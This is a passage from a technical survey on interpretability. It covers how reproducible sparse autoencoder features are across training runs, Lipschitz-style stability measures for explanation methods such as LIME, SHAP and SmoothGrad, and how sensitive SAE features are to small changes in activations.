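Wang and colleagues trained ten SAEs of each kind on synthetic data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions and five features active per sample. Strengths were similar in this data.

| SAE | Agreement between runs | Similarity to the true features | Rank correlation with the true order | Reconstruction error |
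|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed blocks | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The TopK SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, so they agreed partly on wrong features. The ordered SAEs were much closer to the true features. A stabilising method needs this kind of evidence, but the result did not hold up in a second experiment. On synthetic data similar to those of Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and their reconstruction was worse. The TopK SAEs in the first experiment may simply have trained poorly.

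On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, ordered SAEs learned features in a largely reproducible order, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. But average agreement between features was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Ordered SAEs had higher agreement only among the early features, up to somewhere between the 1,024th and the 2,048th. On Pythia-70M, their advantage over one Matryoshka variant ended near the 128th feature. Comparing only the first features of each dictionary favours ordered SAEs, because a method that puts the same features first in every run scores well even if no more features recur overall.

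Later features receive little training signal under this loss. When Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs from the same seed on different text collections, the later features hardly moved from their initial weights. The two SAEs had almost identical feature order and an average similarity of 0.8. With different seeds, training on different collections lowered both the order and similarity scores by 0.1 to 0.2 compared with training on the same collection.

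### Combining several runs

Instead of restricting a single run, training can reward several runs for agreeing. In mutual feature regularisation, from Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, $N$ SAEs train in parallel with the extra loss

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\right),$$

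where MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity. High agreement within such a group is no evidence of quality, since the loss asks for it directly. A fair test of reproducibility would compare SAEs from two groups that trained separately.

Marks and colleagues justify the penalty with synthetic data made from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active per sample. In two ordinary SAEs, a feature's similarity to its partner in the other run correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature, so agreement between runs was a useful but imperfect sign that a feature was real. Each SAE also had about 15 features that closely matched a feature in the other run but no true feature, and these were rarely active.

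The size of this false cluster varied with the initial weights, and in some runs it contained only about five features. Runs with larger clusters had more inactive features, which made them recognisable early, often within 100 training steps. Marks and colleagues therefore restart a run when inactivity exceeds a threshold. Restarting raised the correlation to 0.668, and adding the penalty removed the cluster and recovered more true features. The restarts may account for much of the benefit, because adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction error by only 2.4%.

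On GPT-2, the method improved the reconstruction loss by up to 21%. Those SAEs had trained on only 2 million tokens, so the improvement may reflect faster learning rather than a better final dictionary. Each additional SAE also requires another training run.

Ensembling trains several SAEs and combines them. Gerasimov and colleagues describe two versions from *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025). Naive bagging pools the features of independently initialised SAEs. Boosting, in its usual form, trains each new model on the errors of the previous ones. Bagging makes matches more likely even if no individual SAE improves. If a feature has a 30% chance of a close match in one run, it has a $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, chance of at least one in an ensemble of eight independent runs. The ensemble also has eight times as many features, many of them near-copies, so its agreement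 should be compared with that of a single SAE of the same total size.

Gerasimov and colleagues use a related method that removes the near-copies and returns to the original dictionary size:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in their seed.
2. Go through all their features in turn. Add a feature to a pool if its cosine similarity with every feature already there is below 0.7, and discard it otherwise.
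3. Estimate each pooled feature's reappearance probability from the source SAEs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities.
5. Train it briefly, for about 2 million tokens.

On GPT-2, the new SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable features. With a modest number of source runs, most of the selected features were stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead initialized the new SAE with the lowest-probability features, it reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. Frequently recurring features are therefore a much better starting point than rarely recurring ones.

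The pooled SAE was about as useful as an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a collection of practical tests. It scored higher on predicting a property of the text from a single feature (0.673 versus 0.656) and on automatic descriptions (0.850 versus 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests of whether removing selected features affects only the intended concept (0.258 versus 0.269 and 0.090 versus 0.107). The experiment did not test pooling against known true features.

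The new SAE starts with high reappearance probabilities because selection favours features that recur in the source runs. In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues examined, every selected feature started at about 0.3 or more, and brief training then lowered some of these probabilities. They conclude that less reproducible directions help reconstruction and are not just noise. A stricter test would build two pools from separate sets of runs, tune an SAE from each and compare the results.

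Pooling requires several training runs and discards features that appear in only a few of them. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for US Supreme Court citations that had no counterpart in other runs, so pooling would probably drop it. Keeping the whole pool as a reference list would preserve such features for researchers looking for rare ones.

### Changing the training signal

Ordinary training gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, because errors there tend to be large. Directions with little variance have a weak influence on the loss, which may leave the features there poorly determined. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea by reweighting the error $r = \hat{h} - h$:

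$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\lambda$ a small constant that prevents extreme weights. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error, and with $\alpha = 1$ it counts errors relative to the normal variation in each direction. Raising $\alpha$ could make TopK features more stable, but explained variance fell substantially. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since explained variance uses the ordinary squared error, which the new loss no longer minimises. Whether the features became more useful would need a separate test.

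Another approach controls how often features fire. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, divides the features into groups with different target frequencies and adapts each feature's encoder bias during training to meet its group's target. Raising the bias makes a feature fire more often. The targets prevent one run from representing the data with a few very common features while another uses many rare ones. Gerasimov and colleagues cite the method as improving consistency. The researcher still chooses the targets, and if they do not suit the data, every run could arrive at the same poor division. Comparing dictionaries trained with different targets would show how much the features depend on them.

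*FaithfulSAE*, by Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), changes only the SAE's training text. It trains the SAE on text that the studied model generates, because an outside corpus can contain text unlike anything that model learned from. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues report better agreement between seeds with this text. The improvement could come from removing unfamiliar inputs, as intended, but generated text may also cover a narrower range of subjects, which would be easier to represent consistently. Testing SAEs trained on either source on the same outside text, including rare subjects, would help separate the two explanations.

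## Lipschitz measures for explanations of single predictions

LIME and similar methods explain a single prediction by giving each input variable (a word, an image region or a table column) an importance score. Researchers can therefore compare two explanations without the matching that SAE features require. Deciding how much the explanations should be allowed to differ after a small change to the input is harder. Most measures relate the change in the explanation to the change in the input, an idea borrowed from Lipschitz continuity, a condition that limits how fast a function can change.

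### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the most common of these measures in 2018. If $\phi(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, the local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}.$$

A value of 5 means that some input near $x$ has an explanation that differs from the explanation of $x$ by five times the distance between the two inputs. For categorical data, where small continuous changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a discrete version that compares $x$ only with other test examples within distance $\varepsilon$.

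Finding the maximum requires a search, but most explainers provide no derivative to guide it, and every new $x'$ requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next input. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per search, but only 40 for the two slowest methods, LIME and SHAP. SHAP credits each variable with its average effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other variables. A limited search can miss the largest ratio, so the estimates for LIME and SHAP are more likely to be too low than those for the other methods, at least if the explainer involves no randomness.

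On a data set with two variables, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier. For a small neural network, their explanations of neighbouring points often contradicted each other. Both methods also gave considerably different explanations for almost identical inputs to random forests trained on tabular data. Some of those differences may have been correct, because the output of a random forest is a step function and can jump between neighbouring inputs.

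The evidence from images is harder to dismiss. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to handwritten digits and applied seven explanation methods to a classifier whose predicted probabilities barely changed. All seven methods were sensitive to small changes, LIME most of all. They also searched for an altered version of a dog photograph and found one that looked the same to a person and moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but its gradient-based explanation was very different. Methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable overall than those that use its gradients.

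Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola stress that no value of the estimate is ideal and use it only to compare methods. Methods that express importance on different scales need a common scale before they are compared, because multiplying every importance score by ten also multiplies the estimate by ten without changing the ranking of the variables.

Recent papers still use the measure. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) adopts the discrete version, and *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses the largest ratio within a small radius to evaluate explanations of vision transformers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists a stricter condition as an axiom: one constant must hold for all pairs of inputs. It notes that plain gradients violate this condition in practice.

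### Averaging gradients over noise

The function $f(x) = \lvert x \rvert$ shows why plain gradients violate the Lipschitz condition. Its gradient is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Between $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, the gradient changes by 2 and the input by 0.02, a ratio of 100. Between −0.0001 and 0.0001 the ratio is 10,000, and it keeps growing as the inputs approach zero, so no constant is large enough. Networks with ReLU units have many such kinks.

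SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, avoids the jump by averaging the gradient over inputs with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the averaged gradient of $\lvert x \rvert$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(x + sZ)\right] = 2\Phi(x/s) - 1,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ its distribution function. This curve rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is

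$$\frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.80}{s}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the ratio between −0.01 and 0.01 falls from 100 to about 8. With $s = 1$, it falls to 0.8, but the explanation becomes less accurate. At $x = 0.5$, the true gradient is 1 and the averaged gradient is 0.38.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, showed that a simplified version of LIME gives the same answer. Their version, C-LIME, draws altered inputs from a Gaussian around $x$ and fits a linear model to the predictions. It leaves out LIME's distance weights, its preference for few variables and its division of continuous variables into bins. With unlimited samples, both C-LIME and SmoothGrad return

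$$\frac{1}{s^2}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a)), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, s^2 I).$$

For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slope of a least-squares fit. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, by which the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of that variable equals the variable's variance times the function's average gradient.

Agarwal and colleagues also claim that if the gradient of $f$ never has a length above $G$, explanations from both methods have a Lipschitz constant of $G/(2s)$, which limits how fast they can change. The function $\lvert x \rvert$ is a counterexample. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at zero, so the claimed limit is $0.5/s$, but the explanation's slope reaches $0.80/s$.

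The error is in one step of the proof. To compare the averages at two inputs, Agarwal and colleagues integrate the absolute difference between the two Gaussian densities and treat the result as the total variation distance, which is half of that integral. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives a valid limit of $G/s$. Using the exact distance between two Gaussians, instead of the inequality in the proof, lowers the limit to $0.80\,G/s$, so $\lvert x \rvert$ is the worst case. Wider noise and a less steep model still guarantee more stable explanations, so the main conclusion holds.

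The guarantee doesn't extend to LIME as most people use it, because by default LIME sorts each continuous variable in tabular data into bins. If one bin ends at age 40, a person aged 39.9 and one aged 40.1 can get completely different explanations, however many samples LIME draws. Two people in the same bin for every variable get identical explanations.

### Other measures of input sensitivity

Several later measures change what the ratio compares or replace the maximum with a probability.

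Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves out the division and reports the largest change in the explanation within a chosen radius. It stays finite when an explanation jumps, but values from studies with different radii aren't comparable. In the same year, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou measured how many of the most important variables stayed in that group after a small change to the input. People usually see only the top of the list, so this overlap is close to what they would notice. But it ignores how much the scores change, so if two variables have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, a shift of 0.02 can replace the top one.

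In 2022 Chirag Agarwal and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who had both worked on the study of C-LIME, and other colleagues objected that the local Lipschitz estimate assumes the studied model behaves similarly on similar inputs. One of their relative stability measures divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the input. Two others replace the change in the input with the change in the model's internal representations or in its outputs. The input-based measure depends on where the input's scale has its zero, so a temperature could get a different score in Celsius than in kelvin. For $\lvert x \rvert$ the ratio never exceeds 2, because the input has to change by more than 100% to cross the kink at zero. For $\lvert x - 5 \rvert$, which has the same kink at 5, the ratio is about 500 between 5.01 and 4.99.

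Astuteness, from Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, is the probability that two nearby inputs have similar explanations:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\left(\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\middle|\; \lVert x - x' \rVert \le r\right).$$

Astuteness draws both inputs from the data distribution, so rare failures have little effect on it. Suppose $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and $r = 0.1$. Only 2.6% of nearby pairs lie on opposite sides of zero, and in every other pair the gradient of $\lvert x \rvert$ is the same at both points. Astuteness is therefore 97.4% for every $\lambda$ below 20, although the local Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit near zero. The table compares the measures on this example.

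| Measure | What it computes | Result for the gradient of the absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in explanation per unit of input change | No upper limit near zero |
| Maximum sensitivity | Largest change in explanation within a radius | 2 wherever the radius reaches across zero |
| Overlap of top variables | Share of top variables that stay on top | Perfect, because there is only one variable |
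| Relative input stability | Proportional change in explanation per proportional change in input | Less than 2 |
| Astuteness | Share of nearby pairs with similar explanations | 97.4% |

Someone who has to rely on individual explanations, such as those for loan decisions, needs to know the worst case. Astuteness is better suited to choosing a method for a whole data set.

### How the studied model limits stability

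Khan and colleagues proved that smooth models have stable explanations for three kinds of explainer. Their argument is simplest for SHAP. Suppose that the model's prediction changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. A SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two predictions, one with the variable present and one with it removed. Each of the two can change by at most $L\lVert x - x' \rVert$, so their difference can change by at most twice that. The weights sum to 1, so the limit also holds for the average. With $d$ variables, the whole explanation can change by at most $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a single score, which gives

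$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2.$$

The same limit holds for methods that remove one variable at a time. RISE averages the predictions over random subsets that include a variable, so its limit has no factor of 2 because it does not subtract predictions.

This theorem requires less of the model than plain gradients seem to, judging by the theorem for SmoothGrad. The function $\lvert x \rvert$ is Lipschitz continuous with $L = 1$, but its gradient jumps at zero. If removing the variable means setting it to zero, the SHAP score is $\lvert x \rvert$, which is 0.01 at both −0.01 and 0.01. The gradient and the SHAP score can differ in stability and both be correct, because the gradient describes how the prediction would respond to a small change in the variable, while the SHAP score describes how much the variable has contributed to the prediction.

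Many models are smooth in most places but not everywhere, so Khan and colleagues also consider models that meet the condition for at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of nearby pairs. Methods that remove one variable then have an astuteness of at least $1 - \alpha$. The guarantee for SHAP can be weaker, because the condition may fail more often on inputs with missing variables. For RISE, they prove a guarantee only for models that always meet the condition.

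Their experiments agree with the theory. When they trained a neural network with a constraint on its Lipschitz constant, the explanations from all three kinds of explainer became more astute. Astuteness also stayed above the predicted minimum in every combination of data set, classifier and explainer. But the minimum was often far below the measured astuteness. The gap, averaged over a range of $\lambda$, was between 0.003 and 0.761. For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the formula allows a SHAP explanation to change 56 times as fast as the prediction. The test was also not very local, because they set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby.

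A researcher explaining a finished model can't use the constraint, since retraining would produce a different model. The result is more useful for interpreting an unstable explanation, because the instability may come from the model being explained rather than the explainer.

The ranking of explainers also depends on the model. Khan and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on four data sets with a neural network and with logistic regression. They scored each explainer by its astuteness, averaged over values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.1, so higher is better.

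| Data set | Neural network: SHAP | Neural network: LIME | Logistic regression: SHAP | Logistic regression: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.209 | 0.029 |
| Home equity loans | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.177 | 0.045 |
| Criminal sentencing (COMPAS) | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.160 | 0.352 |
| Adult income | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

LIME was more stable than SHAP on every data set with the neural network, but SHAP was more stable on three of the four with logistic regression. Khan and colleagues also list relative input stability scores, which identify the same method as more stable in only five of the eight comparisons. The widespread view that SHAP is more stable than LIME therefore holds only for some models and measures. The results may also partly reflect differences in the scale of the scores, because astuteness compares distances without rescaling them.

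### Sampling noise

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, use random sampling, so their explanations can change even when the input stays the same. Definitions of stability often combine this sampling noise with sensitivity to the input. *ABLE* (2025), for example, requires that an explanation change little under either slight input noise or a new sampling seed.

A short calculation separates them. Let $\hat\phi(x)$ be the explanation from one run, $\phi(x)$ its average over all seeds, and $V(x)$ the sum of the variances of its scores. For independent runs on two inputs,

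$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x') \rVert^2 = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2 + V(x) + V(x').$$

The first term on the right is the real change in the explanation, and the other two are noise. When $x' = x$, only $2V(x)$ remains, so repeated runs on the same input measure the noise floor. A change in the explanation is evidence of sensitivity only if it clearly exceeds that floor.

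Ignoring the floor is particularly harmful with the local Lipschitz estimate. Suppose two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.02. This noise alone produces a ratio of 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, but a ratio of 20 at a distance of 0.001. A search for the largest ratio will therefore tend to select inputs very close to $x$ and samples that happen to produce large differences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention fixing the sampling seed in their experiments, so part of the instability they found in LIME may be sampling noise. Such noise cannot explain their handwritten-digit result for plain gradients, because a gradient has no random component.

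Fixing the sampling seed for both inputs cancels much of the noise, but the result then applies to one seed, so a researcher should average it over several. Drawing more samples reduces the noise only slowly. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples $n$, so the typical difference between runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit of this form for SmoothGrad. To be within $\epsilon$ of the average explanation with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to use

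$$n \ge C\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

samples, where $C$ is a constant. The number of variables $d$ matters little here because it appears only inside the logarithm. The corresponding number for C-LIME grows at least in proportion to $d$.

In practice, far fewer samples were enough. Agarwal and colleagues explained two-layer neural networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping. With about 100 samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations. In a second test, they explained each input and ten slightly altered copies, then recorded the largest difference between the original's explanation and a copy's. This difference fell towards zero as they increased the number of samples, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off at about 200. The copies were altered just as much when more samples were used, so most of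 the apparent sensitivity with few samples must have been noise.

They also found that narrower noise reduced the number of samples needed, whereas their theorem for C-LIME predicts that the number should grow as $s$ approaches zero. The formula for the variance of a regression coefficient explains the observation. For C-LIME, each score has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\rho^2}{n s^2},$$

where $\rho^2$ is the variance of the predictions that the linear fit leaves unexplained. A smooth model looks almost linear in a small neighbourhood, so $\rho^2$ falls faster than $s^2$. For an exactly linear model $\rho^2$ is zero, and every sufficiently large sample gives the same explanation. This may be one reason why LIME was so stable on the linear classifier in the 2018 experiment.

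For a real explanation, the important question is whether the noise is small enough to trust the ranking of the variables. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular data sets. They then measured how much the distributions of two variables' scores overlap, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If both scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the distance is

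$$\frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\tau}.$$

Conti and colleagues call an explanation $k$-stable if the distances among its top $k$ variables are all at least 0.9. By the formula, the variables' means must then differ by at least about 2.7 standard deviations. Separating two variables whose scores are half as far apart therefore takes about four times as many samples.

With random forests, SHAP rankings were at least as stable as LIME rankings for every input in two data sets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. DiCE, which scores variables by searching for changes that would alter the prediction, was close to a random baseline in some cases. On the two data sets where SHAP did best, its scores were practically identical in every run. This is easy to achieve on small tables, because eight variables have only 256 combinations and a method that draws thousands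 of samples can cover them all. Images and long texts have far too many combinations for that, so these results do not establish that SHAP is also more repeatable for them.

A group of top variables can be stable even when the order within it is not. On one data set, Conti and colleagues could separate LIME's top six variables from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but the top four for only about 30%. Reporting the six as an unordered group would be more reliable there than listing the top four.

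For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures, keeping the division into regions fixed and drawing new random alterations for each run. Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between the runs' rankings to 1 for full agreement, averaged 0.889 for the ten most important regions, equivalent to a mean rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. Two variants that fill the hidden regions with generated image content had values of 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic alterations did not make the runs agree more. The study chose the ten regions by their average score over the runs, which probably increased agreement, because regions with scores near zero would change places more often.

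Visani and colleagues (2020) proposed two stability indices for LIME, one for whether repeated runs select the same variables and one for whether the coefficients agree. S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), uses a statistical test to decide whether the sample is large enough to choose the next variable, and draws more samples if it is not. Both address only sampling noise. A method can give the same explanation for an input in every run, yet its explanation can still change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

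### When an explanation should change

The main objection to all these measures is that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. For example, a loan model may rely on income below a threshold and ignore it above. An explainer that gives the same explanation for two applicants on either side of the threshold is wrong about at least one of them, but it gets a better stability score than a correct explainer.

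Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tested an extreme case, an explainer that ignores the input and always returns the same scores. Their reliability score is $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation, here between successive time steps. To measure usefulness, they trained a linear model on the variables that each explainer ranked highest. The constant explainer had a perfect reliability score of 1, but the linear model explained none of the variance ($R^2 = -0.0002$). Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a reliability of 0.21 but an $R^2$ of 0.87.

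That low score is not necessarily a fault, because the input changes from one time step to the next. When Sengupta and colleagues instead added small random noise to the input, the average change for the same method was 0.136, corresponding to a reliability of 0.88. The constant explainer still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin.

Comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour partly answers the objection. The relative stability measure based on outputs does this by allowing a large change in the explanation when the output changes a lot. Local Surrogate Stability, which *There is More to Attention* takes from Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023), treats the explanation as a linear approximation of the model around an input and penalises it for changing when the model's behaviour does not. Neither measure detects a constant explainer by itself, because both penalise only changes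 in the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on the object and partly on background noise that matters for some images and not for others. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise's influence, even if this makes the explanation unstable. Someone using the classifier to learn about the object needs to know which aspects it uses consistently, and may want an explanation that is more stable than the model itself. The second aim justifies smoothing, but a smoothed explanation describes a neighbourhood of inputs and should not be presented as an account of the single prediction.

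Simple models let researchers check stability against a known answer. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used logistic regression, where the log odds are a sum of one term per variable, $w_m x_m$, and these terms are the true importance scores. Across 20 tabular data sets, LIME was the least stable of three methods, with an average local Lipschitz estimate of 2.17, compared with 0.17 for SHAP and 0.19 for a method that shuffles one variable at a time. But LIME was also the most accurate of the three by two of three similarity measures.

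LIME's lead in accuracy depended on how Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had scaled the data before training. Under two alternative scalings, SHAP was more accurate by all three measures. For naive Bayes, another simple classifier, LIME was more accurate than SHAP under every scaling, even though LIME's Lipschitz estimate was about six times as high. A less stable method can therefore be more accurate, but the size and direction of the difference in accuracy vary with the model and the data.

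The stability figures also have weaknesses. The printed formula for the local Lipschitz estimate uses the model's output where the original formula uses the explanation. The printed version would give all three methods the same value, so the reported numbers presumably come from the correct one. The noise was also large, with a standard deviation of 1 on variables scaled to the same spread, so an altered input could be as far from the original input as another typical data point.

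These simple models also provide a target range for the ratio. If variable $m$ changes by $\delta_m$, its true score changes by $w_m \delta_m$, so the correct ratio lies between the smallest and the largest absolute weight. An explainer misses real differences between inputs if its ratio is well below this range, and adds false ones if it is well above. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would show whether SHAP's ratio of 0.17 is good or too low. For complex models nobody knows the correct ratio, so a stability score needs a separate test of accuracy.

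### Explainers trained once for all inputs

Some explainers don't need a new fit for every input. FastSHAP trains a neural network to output approximate SHAP scores directly, and L2X trains one to select a few important variables. CXPlain trains a network to predict how much each variable matters to the studied model's prediction. These methods are called amortised because one compute-intensive training run serves all later explanations.

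Trained explainers, like SAEs, usually give the same answer each time someone queries them with the same input. The repeated-run test of Conti and colleagues would then find no noise. The randomness occurs during training, where the initial weights and the order of the data may affect every explanation the network later produces. A researcher with only one trained explainer can't see this effect.

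The available tests mostly concern other kinds of change. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues cite a study by Camburu and colleagues in which L2X was more robust than LIME and SHAP to irrelevant variables in a sentiment task. Khan and colleagues found that CXPlain had higher astuteness than SHAP and RISE on the data sets they compared, and repeated the comparison over 20 runs of each explainer. Even if each run retrained CXPlain, similar astuteness in every run would not mean similar explanations, because two networks can both respond smoothly to small input changes and still rank the variables differently.

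Schwab and Karlen came closer to a seed test in 2019 with CXPlain. They trained several copies of the explainer on random resamples of the data and used the disagreement among their scores as a measure of uncertainty. This measure mixes the effects of the data and the initial weights, but users can still see from it which scores depend on the training run.

A direct seed test of FastSHAP or L2X would be simpler than one for SAEs because it needs no matching step. A researcher would train the explainer with several seeds on the same data and compare the scores for the same inputs. On a table with eight variables, the researcher could also calculate exact SHAP scores from the 256 combinations of variables and check whether the FastSHAP networks all produce the correct scores or share the same error.

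## How sparse autoencoder features respond to small input changes

A trained SAE always gives the same features for the same activation vector, so two inputs can differ in their features only if their activations differ. As with the local Lipschitz estimate, researchers can divide the distance between the two inputs' features by the distance between their activation vectors. This ratio has an upper limit for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

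### Continuous and discontinuous encoders

ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and the encoder bias is the same for both inputs. The codes of two activation vectors $h$ and $h'$ therefore satisfy

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le \lVert W_{\text{enc}}(h - h') \rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\,\lVert h - h' \rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value of $W_{\text{enc}}$, is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. If every encoder vector has length 1, $\sigma_{\max}$ is at least $\sqrt{F/d}$, or about 4.6 for 16,384 features and 768 dimensions. Real changes are usually smaller, because features that stay at zero add nothing. If the same 64 features are active on both inputs and their encoder vectors point in random directions, the limit is only about 1.3.

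In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature with a threshold of 0.5 jumps from 0 to 0.5 as soon as its pre-activation (the encoder's value before the nonlinearity) passes the threshold. The theory in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires Lipschitz continuity, which rules out such jumps, so the paper includes JumpReLU only in its experiments. BatchTopK SAEs jump in the same way because they use a fixed threshold after training.

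A TopK SAE jumps when two features change places at the cutoff. Take $k = 1$ and two features with pre-activations of 1.00 and 0.99. TopK keeps the first, so the code is $(1.00, 0)$. Raising the second pre-activation by 0.02 makes it the larger one, and the code becomes $(0, 1.01)$. The code has moved by

$$\sqrt{1.00^2 + 1.01^2} \approx 1.42,$$

which is 71 times the change in the pre-activation. If the gap is $g$ and the second pre-activation rises by $2g$, the ratio is about $0.71/g$. It reaches about 700 for a gap of 0.001 and grows without limit as the gap closes.

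Such large ratios occur only near a tie. Suppose the first pre-activation is always 1 and the second is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Raising the second by 0.02 then switches the active feature in 2% of cases and has no effect in the others. The code moves by about 0.028 on average, which is 1.4 times the change in the pre-activation. An encoder can therefore be stable on average even though this ratio has no upper bound in the worst case.

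The reconstruction can move much less than the code. At an exact tie, where both pre-activations equal $\theta$, it jumps by

$$\theta\,\lVert d_1 - d_2 \rVert = \theta\sqrt{2 - 2c},$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder vectors. In the example, the reconstruction moves by 1.42 if the decoder vectors are perpendicular, but by only 0.14 if their cosine is 0.99. Two features this similar probably have almost the same meaning, so the swap makes little difference to someone reading their labels. A score that counts shared features would still treat it as a complete change.

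Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, described the same jump in ordinary neural networks. They introduced it deliberately, because discontinuous outputs make gradient-based attacks less effective. In their analysis, a smaller $k$ makes the jumps larger, because the tied values are higher, and in a wider layer a smaller input change is enough to switch which units are active.

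Even for a ReLU SAE, the upper limit comes from the simple encoder, not from the sparse coding problem it approximates. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider the ideal code, which minimises the L1 loss separately for each activation vector. If two active decoder vectors have a cosine of $c$, this code can move by $1/\sqrt{1 - c}$ times the change in the activation, or 10 times for a cosine of 0.99. They argue that a one-step encoder can't follow a code that changes this quickly, and that this is why many features die during training.

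Their remedy adds $\lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert^2$ to the loss. If the reconstruction term is half the squared error, the ideal code then moves by at most $1/\sqrt{8\lambda_2}$ times the change in the activation, or about 3.5 times for $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. They evaluate reconstruction, sparsity, dead features and dictionary geometry, but not stability on real text, so greater stability there remains a prediction.

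### How often real SAEs switch features

Small input changes often alter which features a TopK SAE selects. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, changed the strength of single features at one layer of a Pythia model and recorded which features an SAE at the next layer selected. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed the later SAE's selection in 74–89% of cases, and weakening it by 10% changed the selection in 19–25%.

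Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the code. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a feature also switched others on or off in 69% of cases, but the switched features contributed only 5% of the squared change because a ReLU feature's activation starts from zero.

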